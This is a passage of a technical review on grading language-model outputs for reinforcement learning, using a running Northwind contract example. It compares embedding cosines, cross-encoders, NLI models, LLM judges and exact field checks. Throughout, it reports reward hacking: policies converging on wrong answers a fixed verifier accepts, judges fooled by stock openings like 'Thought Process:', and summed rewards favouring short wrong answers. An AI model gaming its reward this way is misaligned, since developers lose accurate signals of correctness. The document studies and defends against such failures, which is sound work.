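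Mohr and colleagues made their hard negatives by rule. They inserted "not" after the first verb of a definition, replaced a word with its antonym, or used one of three rules to swap in a different definition. The base encoder was again all-mpnet-base-v2, and the 3.3 million training pairs came from the dictionaries WordNet and Wiktionary. Their test avoids the word-overlap problem because the comparison text is a term that appears in neither definition. The untrained encoder's AUROC of 0.470 on negation is therefore close to what Frias found for the weaker encoders after matching the overlap.

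The trained encoder's score of 0.98 may overstate what it learned, because the same five rules produced the training data and the tests. Dictionary definitions rarely say what something is not, so almost every training text containing "is not" was a negative. An encoder could score high by moving all such texts away from all terms, which wouldn't help it recognise that "Northwind is barred from ending the contract" agrees with "Northwind may not end the contract". It is also suspicious that the untrained encoder easily rejected random definitions (0.903) but not definitions of a different type of thing (0.453), which ought to be at least as easy. The rule that generated the latter may not produce quite what its description says, and the trained encoder, which scored 0.98 on it, may have learned to recognise patterns the rule leaves in the text.

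The form of the loss mattered too. Mohr and colleagues trained on the hard negatives with a separate term that classifies each pair on its own as a match or a non-match. When they moved the hard negatives into the InfoNCE sum instead, the AUROC for negation fell from 0.980 to 0.798. They think the other texts in the batch diluted the signal from the hard negatives. But in the Northwind example a high-scoring denial makes up most of the sum, and *Your Prompt Should Do More* also predicts that such negatives will dominate. Another possible explanation is that InfoNCE only compares texts that share an anchor, while this AUROC pools the scores for all anchors. If so, 0.798 understates how well the InfoNCE-trained model would work in group-relative training, which also compares only answers to the same prompt.

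### Reweighting the embedding without retraining

Cao proposes a cheaper method that leaves the encoder as it is. A cosine is a sum with one term for each entry of the embeddings, so it is possible to work out how much each entry contributes. For a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation, Cao subtracts entry k's contribution to the similarity with the negation from its contribution to the similarity with the paraphrase. The average of this difference over many examples, scaled so that the largest is 1, is v_k. The entry's weight is then

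w_k = e^(a·v_k) / (e^(a·v₁) + e^(a·v₂) + …)

and the grader multiplies both embeddings by these weights before it computes the cosine. With a = 0 all the weights are equal and nothing changes. A larger a puts more emphasis on the entries that help to tell negations from paraphrases. Unlike whitening, this method enlarges only the signals that have proved useful on examples.

Cao learned the weights from close paraphrases in the STS benchmark and automatically generated negations of them. On new pairs from the same source, the eight newer encoders ranked the paraphrase above the negation in 81.9% of cases, up from 77.3%. The best encoder, mxbai-embed-large-v1, improved from 83.6% to 89.3%. Correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

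When Cao applied the same weights to the harder SemAntoNeg test, accuracy rose only from 58.6% to 61.0%, and on two of the encoders it hardly changed. But when Cao learned new weights from just 200 SemAntoNeg examples, accuracy on the rest of that test rose from 59.2% to 73.7%. The embeddings evidently contained the information needed for the harder test, but in different entries from the ones selected using simple negations. A developer could collect 200 examples of each error they know about, but not of an error that the policy hasn't made yet.

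All of these results are about ranking. Cao doesn't measure whether the gap between paraphrase and negation became any wider.

### Changed facts and a model's own mistakes

Encoder developers have started using language models to write hard negatives with changed facts. *ATIR* (2026), a project on searching mixed audio and text, prompts a model to change "key facts, entities, dates, numbers, or conclusions" while staying on the same topic. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) uses GPT-5 to write passages that keep a query's topic and wording but contradict it or fail to answer it. Both are meant to improve search, so a good result on their benchmarks wouldn't show that "90 days" now scores well below "30 days". Deng and colleagues doubt that numbers should be handled like other words and suggest designing a separate treatment for them.

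A harder negative isn't necessarily false. In *Negative Matters*, Pan, Duan and colleagues (2025) had language models write four negatives for each query, from very similar to dissimilar, and trained an encoder on the easy ones first. It averaged 67.0 on MTEB, a standard collection of embedding benchmarks, just ahead of the 66.6 of a comparable encoder trained on more than twice as much data. But they asked the models for different degrees of similarity, not for contradictions, and MTEB doesn't test whether an encoder can distinguish contradiction from low similarity. At their reported temperature of 1, training would push the negated copy in the Northwind example away only 1.4 times as hard as the cafeteria sentence.

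Hoche and colleagues have the most promising training data for a grader, because their negatives are mistakes that a language model really made. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same factual questions repeatedly, and a larger model marked each answer as right or wrong. Two right answers to a question form a matching pair, and a wrong answer to it is the hard negative. The encoder reads the question along with each answer. The loss for each triple is

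max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + 0.2)

which pushes until the wrong answer scores 0.2 below the right one and then stops. Unlike InfoNCE, this sets the minimum gap directly.

There is only indirect evidence of how large the gap becomes. Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in each of 1,000 right answers, for example by replacing Paris with Madrid. An ordinary encoder gave these pairs an average cosine of 0.91, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it would treat most of them as the same answer. They used the same cut-off with the encoder they trained to group sampled answers by meaning. The resulting measure of disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.610 when an NLI model did the grouping. This suggests that many conflicting answers score below 0.5 on the trained encoder. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" scored 0.975 on it, so at least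 one harmless rewording barely lowered the score.

There is also evidence that this training transfers. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on one model's answers to one dataset and tested it on six other models and six other datasets, half of them with questions about images. The trained encoder improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons. The average AUROC changed by only 0.009 across six base encoders, so the training data mattered much more than the choice of encoder. Removing the question from the input lowered the average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742.

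These tests measure how well disagreement predicts a wrong answer, which isn't the same as grading against a reference. The method also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is true when the question asks for the capital of France, but not when it asks for the name of a French river or for an explanation that could correctly stress different points. The questions have short factual answers, so the encoder mostly had to learn which name or date answers the question. It is unknown whether the encoder would detect one wrong figure in a paragraph about a contract.

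### What the encoder loses

Training on contradictions makes an encoder worse at some other tasks. These are the average MTEB scores by type of task, as Truong and colleagues report them:

| Task | Base encoder | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 65.1 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 38.5 | 36.9 |
| Search | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
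| Average of all task types | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

The overall average makes the loss look small because it gives each type of task equal weight, so the only summarisation dataset counts as much as all 15 search datasets combined. Weighting every dataset equally raises HedgeMPNet's loss from 1.7 points to about 2.9.

Some of the largest losses come from tasks where an encoder scores higher by placing opposing texts close together. NegMPNet's score fell from 46.5 to 19.5 on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument, and from 65.6 to 30.8 on SciFact, where the task is to find studies that support or refute a claim. These results are bad for search but roughly what grading requires. The lawyer's search engine should place a clause that permits something close to one that forbids it, but a grader has to keep them apart.

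Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* by training four encoders on search questions, with and without added hard negatives that negated a sentence, swapped its roles or reversed a spatial relation. On unfamiliar search collections, the added negatives lowered the score by 8% to 9% on three encoders and by 40% on the fourth. They clearly lowered the cosines of negated and spatially reversed sentences, but role swaps remained hard to separate. Both versions trained for the same amount of time, so the one with added negatives probably saw fewer ordinary search examples, which may explain part of the drop in search scores.

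Their explanation draws on earlier theoretical work. If a text about Northwind and Contoso must lie close to other texts about either company, its best position is roughly the sum of the two companies' directions. Swapping the companies' roles doesn't change that position, as in the toy encoder. The argument shows that some pairs of texts with swapped roles must be hard to separate, but not how many. It also depends on how strictly the encoder has to group texts by topic.

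A little geometry suggests that there is room for compromise. If two clauses each have a cosine of c with the lawyer's query, the angle between them is at most twice the angle between either one and the query. Their cosine with each other is therefore at least

2c² − 1

If the permitting and forbidding clauses each have a cosine of 0.9 with the query, their cosine with each other can be as low as 0.62. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with the query, they can be at right angles to each other. An encoder could therefore place both clauses near the query and still keep them well apart. Mohr and colleagues' encoder lost almost no search performance, though they tested it on the same kind of dictionary entries it was trained on.

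A developer who only needs a grader can ignore most of these losses, since the company's search engine can go on using the original encoder. But the grader must still recognise paraphrases, or it will give low scores to correct answers that are worded differently. NegMPNet largely kept this ability on ordinary English, and its score on the STS benchmark rose slightly, from 83.4 to 84.2. Its score fell from 80.4 to 64.5 on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentences, and from 90.2 to 77.7 on a test of finding duplicate technical questions. The losses seem largest on specialised text, where many developers would want to use such a grader.

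### Errors outside the hard-negative set

A policy's errors change during training in response to the grader, while a benchmark contains a fixed set of errors. Suppose a developer replaces the encoder with one trained on negations. The negated copy's score drops from 0.96 to 0.60, but the other cosines don't change, so the Contoso and 90-day copies both still score 0.92. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of NegMPNet's results.

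| Answer | Correct? | Cosine | Advantage at first | Advantage once the denials are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | Yes | 0.90 | +0.48 | −1.41 |
| 90-day copy | No | 0.92 | +0.63 | +0.71 |
| Contoso copy | No | 0.92 | +0.63 | +0.71 |
| Negated copy | No | 0.60 | −1.73 | – |

At first the new encoder is a clear improvement. It gives the faithful rewording a positive advantage, where the old one would have given it −1.15, and training quickly removes the denials. But the denials also made the correct answer look good by comparison. Once they are gone, the standard deviation shrinks, and a difference of 0.02 is enough to give the correct answer a large negative advantage. The policy then shifts to two other errors that the encoder can't detect.

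Training can only reinforce errors that the policy sometimes makes. If the policy almost never confuses the two companies, there may be no Contoso copies to reinforce, as with the rarer harmful phrases in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. A correct answer would also still outscore wrong ones written in the same style. The danger is greatest for mistakes that are common at the start of training and missing from the hard negatives. For a contract model, these might include dropping a condition, changing "may" to "must" or giving the notice period from a different clause.

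Hoche and colleagues' method suggests a way to keep the encoder up to date as the policy changes. The developer could pause training from time to time, sample answers from the current policy, have a judge model or an expert mark them, and retrain the encoder on the new mistakes. The judge would have to be reliable enough to serve as the reward itself, but it would need to mark only a few thousand answers per round, and the encoder could then score many more with little compute. Each retrained encoder would still score some wrong answers too high, and training would push the policy toward them until the next round.

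Before using an encoder as a reward, a developer can estimate how well it generalizes to new kinds of error by leaving one kind out of its training data and testing on it. For example, they could train on negations and swapped names, then test on changed numbers, using correct and incorrect answers that share the same number of words with the reference. If the scores for wrong numbers fall as little as NegMPNet's did, the encoder has learned to detect only the kinds of error it was trained on, and the policy will probably find others.

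## Checks that compare the facts directly

Even a retrained encoder summarises each text separately, so it can't match words in one against words in the other. A cross-encoder instead takes the output and the reference as one text, with a separator between them, and returns a single score. Each layer updates every word's vector using the words of both texts, so the network can match "may not" in one against "may" in the other, or "90" against "30".

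According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), direct comparison requires a full run of the network for every pair, whereas a search engine can store embeddings and reuse them. Reuse helps less in grading, because every output is new and needs its own run even with an embedding reward.

Reading the texts together lets the network compare them, but it still has to learn how. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof et al., 2025) tested many models on NevIR, the benchmark of document pairs that differ in a negation. People get nearly all of the pairs right.

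| Model | How it reads the texts | Pairs matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25% |
| text-embedding-3-large | Separately | 23% |
| GritLM-7B, the best encoder | Separately | 39% |
| Cross-encoder trained on similarity ratings | Together | 25% |
| Cross-encoder trained on NLI data | Together | 30% |
| jina-reranker-v2, the best cross-encoder | Together | 65% |
| GPT-4o | Together | 70% |
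| o3-mini | Together | 77% |

The cross-encoder trained on similarity ratings does no better than guessing, probably because those ratings are higher for texts that share a topic. The NLI model's low score may be partly due to the task, since a search query isn't a statement that a document can contradict. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) also found that this NLI model was the only cross-encoder that did poorly on its negation tests.

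Cross-encoders may also generalise better. Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned four models, each of a different type, on NevIR. Only the cross-encoder also improved on ExcluIR, the test of queries with exclusions.

### NLI models as graders

Grading is closer to what NLI models learn, because the grader can check whether the output entails the reference. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested this on 3,000 answers written by five language models and marked right or wrong by people. They also tried adding a flag for answers that contain the reference word for word. The last two columns below are calculated from their published accuracy, F1 and correlation, which together imply that about 73% of the answers were right.

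| Grader | Accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 83.6% | 19% | 10% |
| NLI model with the text-match flag | 84.5% | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 18% | 13% |

A small NLI model thus matched GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. (The paper's abstract gives 89.9% for both, which doesn't agree with its detailed results.) The flag improves accuracy but accepts more wrong answers, and for a reward that harm outweighs the gain. If the reference were just "30 days", the negated Northwind copy would trigger the flag. Balamurali and Cheng also say their method misses subtleties such as partly correct answers.

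The result also depends on which direction of entailment the grader checks. A grader that checks only whether the answer entails the reference would accept "Northwind may end the contract with 30 days' notice, and Contoso may end it at any time" even if the part about Contoso is false. Checking both directions would catch the addition but also reject answers that add something true. Hoche and colleagues found that NLI models gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, and 0.27 when comparing a full sentence with a bare name such as "Paris". An NLI model also did little better than guessing on the edits written separately for Frias's audit.

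### Accurate graders can still fail as rewards

For mathematics, developers can use a rule-based checker or a model that compares an answer with the reference. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 1,098 answers in *Cooper*. The rule-based checker rejected 37% of the right answers but accepted only 3% of the wrong ones. A small language model judge rejected 1% of the right answers and accepted 11% of the wrong ones.

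They then trained their own verifier, a classifier that reads the question, the reference and the answer. It was 89.4% accurate, against 79.9% for the rules. But when they used it as a fixed reward, the policy's average score on five mathematics tests fell from 54.6% to 29.2%. (These are averages of the separate test scores. The paper prints 38.9% instead of 29.2%.) The less accurate rules raised the average to 57.5%. After about 120 steps with the fixed verifier, the reward jumped to nearly 1 while test accuracy collapsed, so the policy had evidently found wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

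Retraining the verifier at every step prevented this. Hong and colleagues took a correct answer that the rules had accepted, used a language model to introduce an error, and trained the verifier to tell the two versions apart. The policy then reached 58.0%, only half a point better than with the rules alone. The method also needs a reliable checker to supply the correct answers.

LLM judges can accept responses that contain no answer at all. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, single symbols or stock openings fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average and GPT-4o 15% of the time. When researchers trained a policy against a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". Another study in their review found that classifiers resisted simple tricks that fooled text-generating verifiers. However, the verifier that failed in Hong and colleagues' experiment was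 a classifier, so using one doesn't guarantee protection.

Judges can miss ordinary factual errors too. GPT-4o-mini missed a third of the hallucinations in Sinha's test. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted altered figures in a pipeline of AI agents and measured how often four language models detected them. The weakest model caught 49% of the altered dollar amounts and the best caught 86%. Detecting a planted error is a different task from comparing a short answer with a reference, but these rates are a good reason to use code to compare numbers.

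### Averaging and multiplying

A developer may want to keep the embedding reward for style and add a factual check. Let f be 1 if an answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let s be its cosine. The reward could be the average (f + s)/2 or the product f × s. Multiplying is a form of gating, because similarity earns nothing unless the answer passes. Here are both for the four answers from the earlier training example, assuming that the check makes no mistakes:

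| Answer | f | s | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True near-copy | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Negated near-copy | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0 |
| First true rewording | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Second true rewording | 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The denial receives almost half the maximum reward with the average and zero with the product. But the choice hardly matters in this group, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the denial an advantage of about −1.7 with either method. With equal weights and cosines between 0 and 1, the average can't rank a wrong answer above a right one.

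The average and the product give different results when every answer is wrong. Suppose the policy writes the negated copy (0.95), the 90-day copy (0.92), the Contoso copy (0.92) and the cafeteria answer (0.62). The average gives the same advantages as the cosine alone, with +0.72 for the negated copy. The product gives all four a reward of 0, so the policy isn't updated. On prompts the policy never gets right, an averaged reward therefore trains it to write wrong answers that sound more like the reference.

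Averaging is also riskier when similarity has more weight. In the four-answer group, dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them would give the two correct rewordings combined advantages of −0.30 and −0.52. *GDEPO* (2026) shows mathematically that added rewards can penalise correct answers in this way.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why adding rewards together can fail even if each reward is accurate. In the simplest case of their model, one behaviour always earns an easy reward, another earns a hard reward with probability ρ, and neither behaviour earns both. If the two rewards count equally, the easy behaviour earns 1 and the hard one earns ρ on average. Training therefore converges on the easy behaviour whenever ρ is below 1, even if the policy starts by favouring the hard one.

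They tested this by rewarding models for correct answers to mathematics problems and for answers shorter than 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered only "1", which is wrong. A model trained with gating wrote a short derivation and gave the right answer, 4. For a larger model, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts was 58% with gating and 22% with the sum. Giving brevity less weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A right answer in the house style earns both the similarity and correctness rewards, so similarity conflicts less with correctness than brevity does, and the effect should be weaker for embeddings.

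In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied correctness by a style score. A classifier trained alongside the policy supplied this score by estimating the probability that a person wrote the text. With this reward, accuracy on a bug-fixing task rose from 50% to 65%, and the fixes stayed small, like those of human programmers. The style score alone produced small fixes but didn't improve accuracy. An embedding reward may have the same limitation, since the style of a reference is easier to copy than its correctness.

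With the plain product, a correct answer with a cosine of 0.3 gets less than a third of the reward a near-copy gets. *StructReward* (2026) and *What Broke & Why* instead reward an answer for being right and add a gated bonus. A simple version is f × (1 + 0.2s). It raises the advantages of the two true rewordings from +0.42 and +0.37 to about +0.55 each, while the denial's reward stays at 0. But if every answer passes, only similarity separates them, so training will still push correct rewordings towards the reference's wording.

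A negated answer can also earn full reward when the cut-off is applied after averaging. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) takes a weighted average of a cosine, an NLI score and the overlap of named entities, then gives +1 above a cut-off and −1 otherwise. With equal weights, a negated copy with a cosine of 0.95, an NLI score of 0 and perfect entity overlap would average 0.65 and earn full reward at any cut-off below that.

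### The price of a strict check

With gating, a correct answer that fails the check gets as little reward as the sentence about the cafeteria. If the check rejects both true rewordings because it doesn't recognise "thirty", the product is 0.98 for the true near-copy and 0 for the other three answers. The rewordings then get the same advantage as the denial, −0.58.

False rejections also create more groups in which every answer fails. If the policy writes eight answers per prompt and 20% of its answers are right, a perfect check fails all eight about 17% of the time. A check that rejects 37% of right answers, like the rule-based checker above, fails all eight about 34% of the time, even if it never accepts a wrong one. These figures assume independent errors. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a checker's failures on answers to the same question tend to occur together, which would make every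 answer in a group fail even more often.

One remedy is to send only the rejected answers to a second checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that did this with a small language model, which improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But the second checker can also accept wrong answers that the first rejected. If the first accepts 3% of wrong answers and the second accepts 10% of the rest, together they accept about 13%.

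The policy may also adapt to false rejections. When Egashira and colleagues gave no reward to answers in English, the models learned to answer in Chinese. If a check accepts "30" but rejects "thirty", learning to write "30" would be harmless, but the policy can learn this only if it sometimes writes an answer that passes.

### Checking fields exactly

Many of the facts in short answers fit into a few fields that code can compare. For the Northwind prompt, the fields could be the party, whether it may end the contract, and the number of days:

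| Answer | Party | May end it? | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Northwind | Yes | 30 | – |
| Faithful rewording | Northwind | Yes | 30 | Pass |
| Negated copy | Northwind | No | 30 | Fail |
| 90-day copy | Northwind | Yes | 90 | Fail |
| Contoso copy | Contoso | Yes | 30 | Fail |
| Off-topic answer | – | – | – | Fail |

The developer can fill in the reference's fields once and have an expert check them. The simplest way to get the output's fields is to have the policy write them along with its prose answer. The policy could then put "yes" in the field and "may not" in the sentence, so the grader also has to check that they agree. Alternatively, a language model can extract the fields from the prose. It should see only the question and the output, because if it also sees the reference, it might fill in the reference's values instead of what the output said.

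The fields also allow partial credit based on facts. A wrong yes/no field should make the reward 0, because the negated copy gets the other two fields right. Otherwise, the reward could be the fraction of those two fields that are right. The 90-day and Contoso copies would then earn 0.5 and the negated copy 0, so a group with no fully correct answer could still provide a useful signal. Similarity would only add a small bonus to answers with every field right.

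An example in OpenAI's documentation scores a name by approximate match and an email address by exact match, then averages the two, so an answer with the wrong address can still score up to 0.5. Multiplying the two scores would reduce this to 0. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check requirements such as length and required phrases, and language models to judge overall quality. It also averages the scores, so good prose can make up for a failed check.

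Exact comparison needs careful rules. *Omni-R1* (2026) compares answers first as numbers where possible, then as mathematical expressions, and then as text. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms and found that four widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of them. One checker's tolerance also grew with the size of the number, so when the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted any whole number that was off by one. That tolerance might be acceptable for a price in dollars, but not for an invoice number.

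Whether "one month" matches "30 days" depends on the contract. A checker also needs different rules for different questions, such as what the minimum notice is and whether 90 days would be enough. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) turns a checker's recurring mistakes into new rules, adding a rule only if it doesn't overturn verdicts that were already correct.

Comparing fields misses any error that no field covers. "Northwind may end the contract with 30 days' notice if Contoso agrees" passes all three checks, although the added condition could make the right worthless. An NLI model or a judge could look for such additions, with the weaknesses described above. For a long explanation, a list of fields will probably cover only a small part of what could be wrong.

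### A test before training

Before using any grader as a reward, a developer can test it on true and false variants of each reference, with close and distant wording for both, as in Frias's design. For an error in the notice period, the four variants could be:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Close wording | Northwind may end the contract with 30 days' warning (0.80) | Northwind may end the contract with 90 days' notice (0.80) |
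| Distant wording | Northwind is free to terminate the agreement if it gives thirty days' warning (0.16) | Northwind is free to terminate the agreement if it gives ninety days' warning (0.16) |

The numbers in brackets are the Jaccard overlap with the reference. The developer should calculate them before running the grader, because overlap is hard to balance by intuition. In Frias's first hand-written set, the two classes of variants were supposed to have similar overlap but averaged 0.72 and 0.52.

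The main result is how often the true variant outscores the false one within each row, reported separately for negations, numbers, names, swapped roles and weakened obligations because combining the rows could hide a failure on one kind of wording. For a pass/fail check, the developer should choose the cut-off on one set of texts and test it on another. Frias found that the best cosine cut-offs for close and distant wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, so a single cut-off may not work for both.

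Comparing the false close variant with the true distant one is also useful as a separate stress test. A policy may well produce both answers to the same prompt, and the reward then has to score the true one higher.

Someone else should then write a second set of variants, ideally without seeing the first. The test should also include answers that the policy wrote, marked by experts, and attempts to cheat, such as an empty answer, a single colon, the question repeated, a list of keywords and a stock opening. Small test sets can give false confidence. If a grader accepts none of 100 wrong answers, its true error rate could still be about 3%, and a policy that samples thousands of answers may find wrong ones that the grader accepts.

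### Measuring accuracy during training

A grader that passes these tests can still fail later, because the policy's answers change during training. The developer should measure factual accuracy at regular intervals on a fixed set of prompts that aren't used for training, with a method that isn't part of the reward. Expert marking is the safest method. A different judge model is cheaper, but it may share the grader's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine judges overlapped so much that their votes were worth only about two independent ones.

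The training log should show accuracy next to the reward, with separate counts for wrong polarity, numbers and names. Otherwise, a drop in polarity errors could hide a rise in wrong numbers, such as notice periods. With 200 marked answers and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, so one small drop could be chance. If the reward keeps rising over several checks while accuracy stays flat or falls, that is a reason to stop training, inspect the highest-scoring wrong answers and return to an earlier version of the policy.

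Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the grader's false acceptances and false rejections on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. For the Northwind model, an expert would check a sample of accepted answers against the contracts and count those with the wrong party, the wrong number of days or a misplaced "not". The expert would also check a sample of rejected answers for any that were correct.
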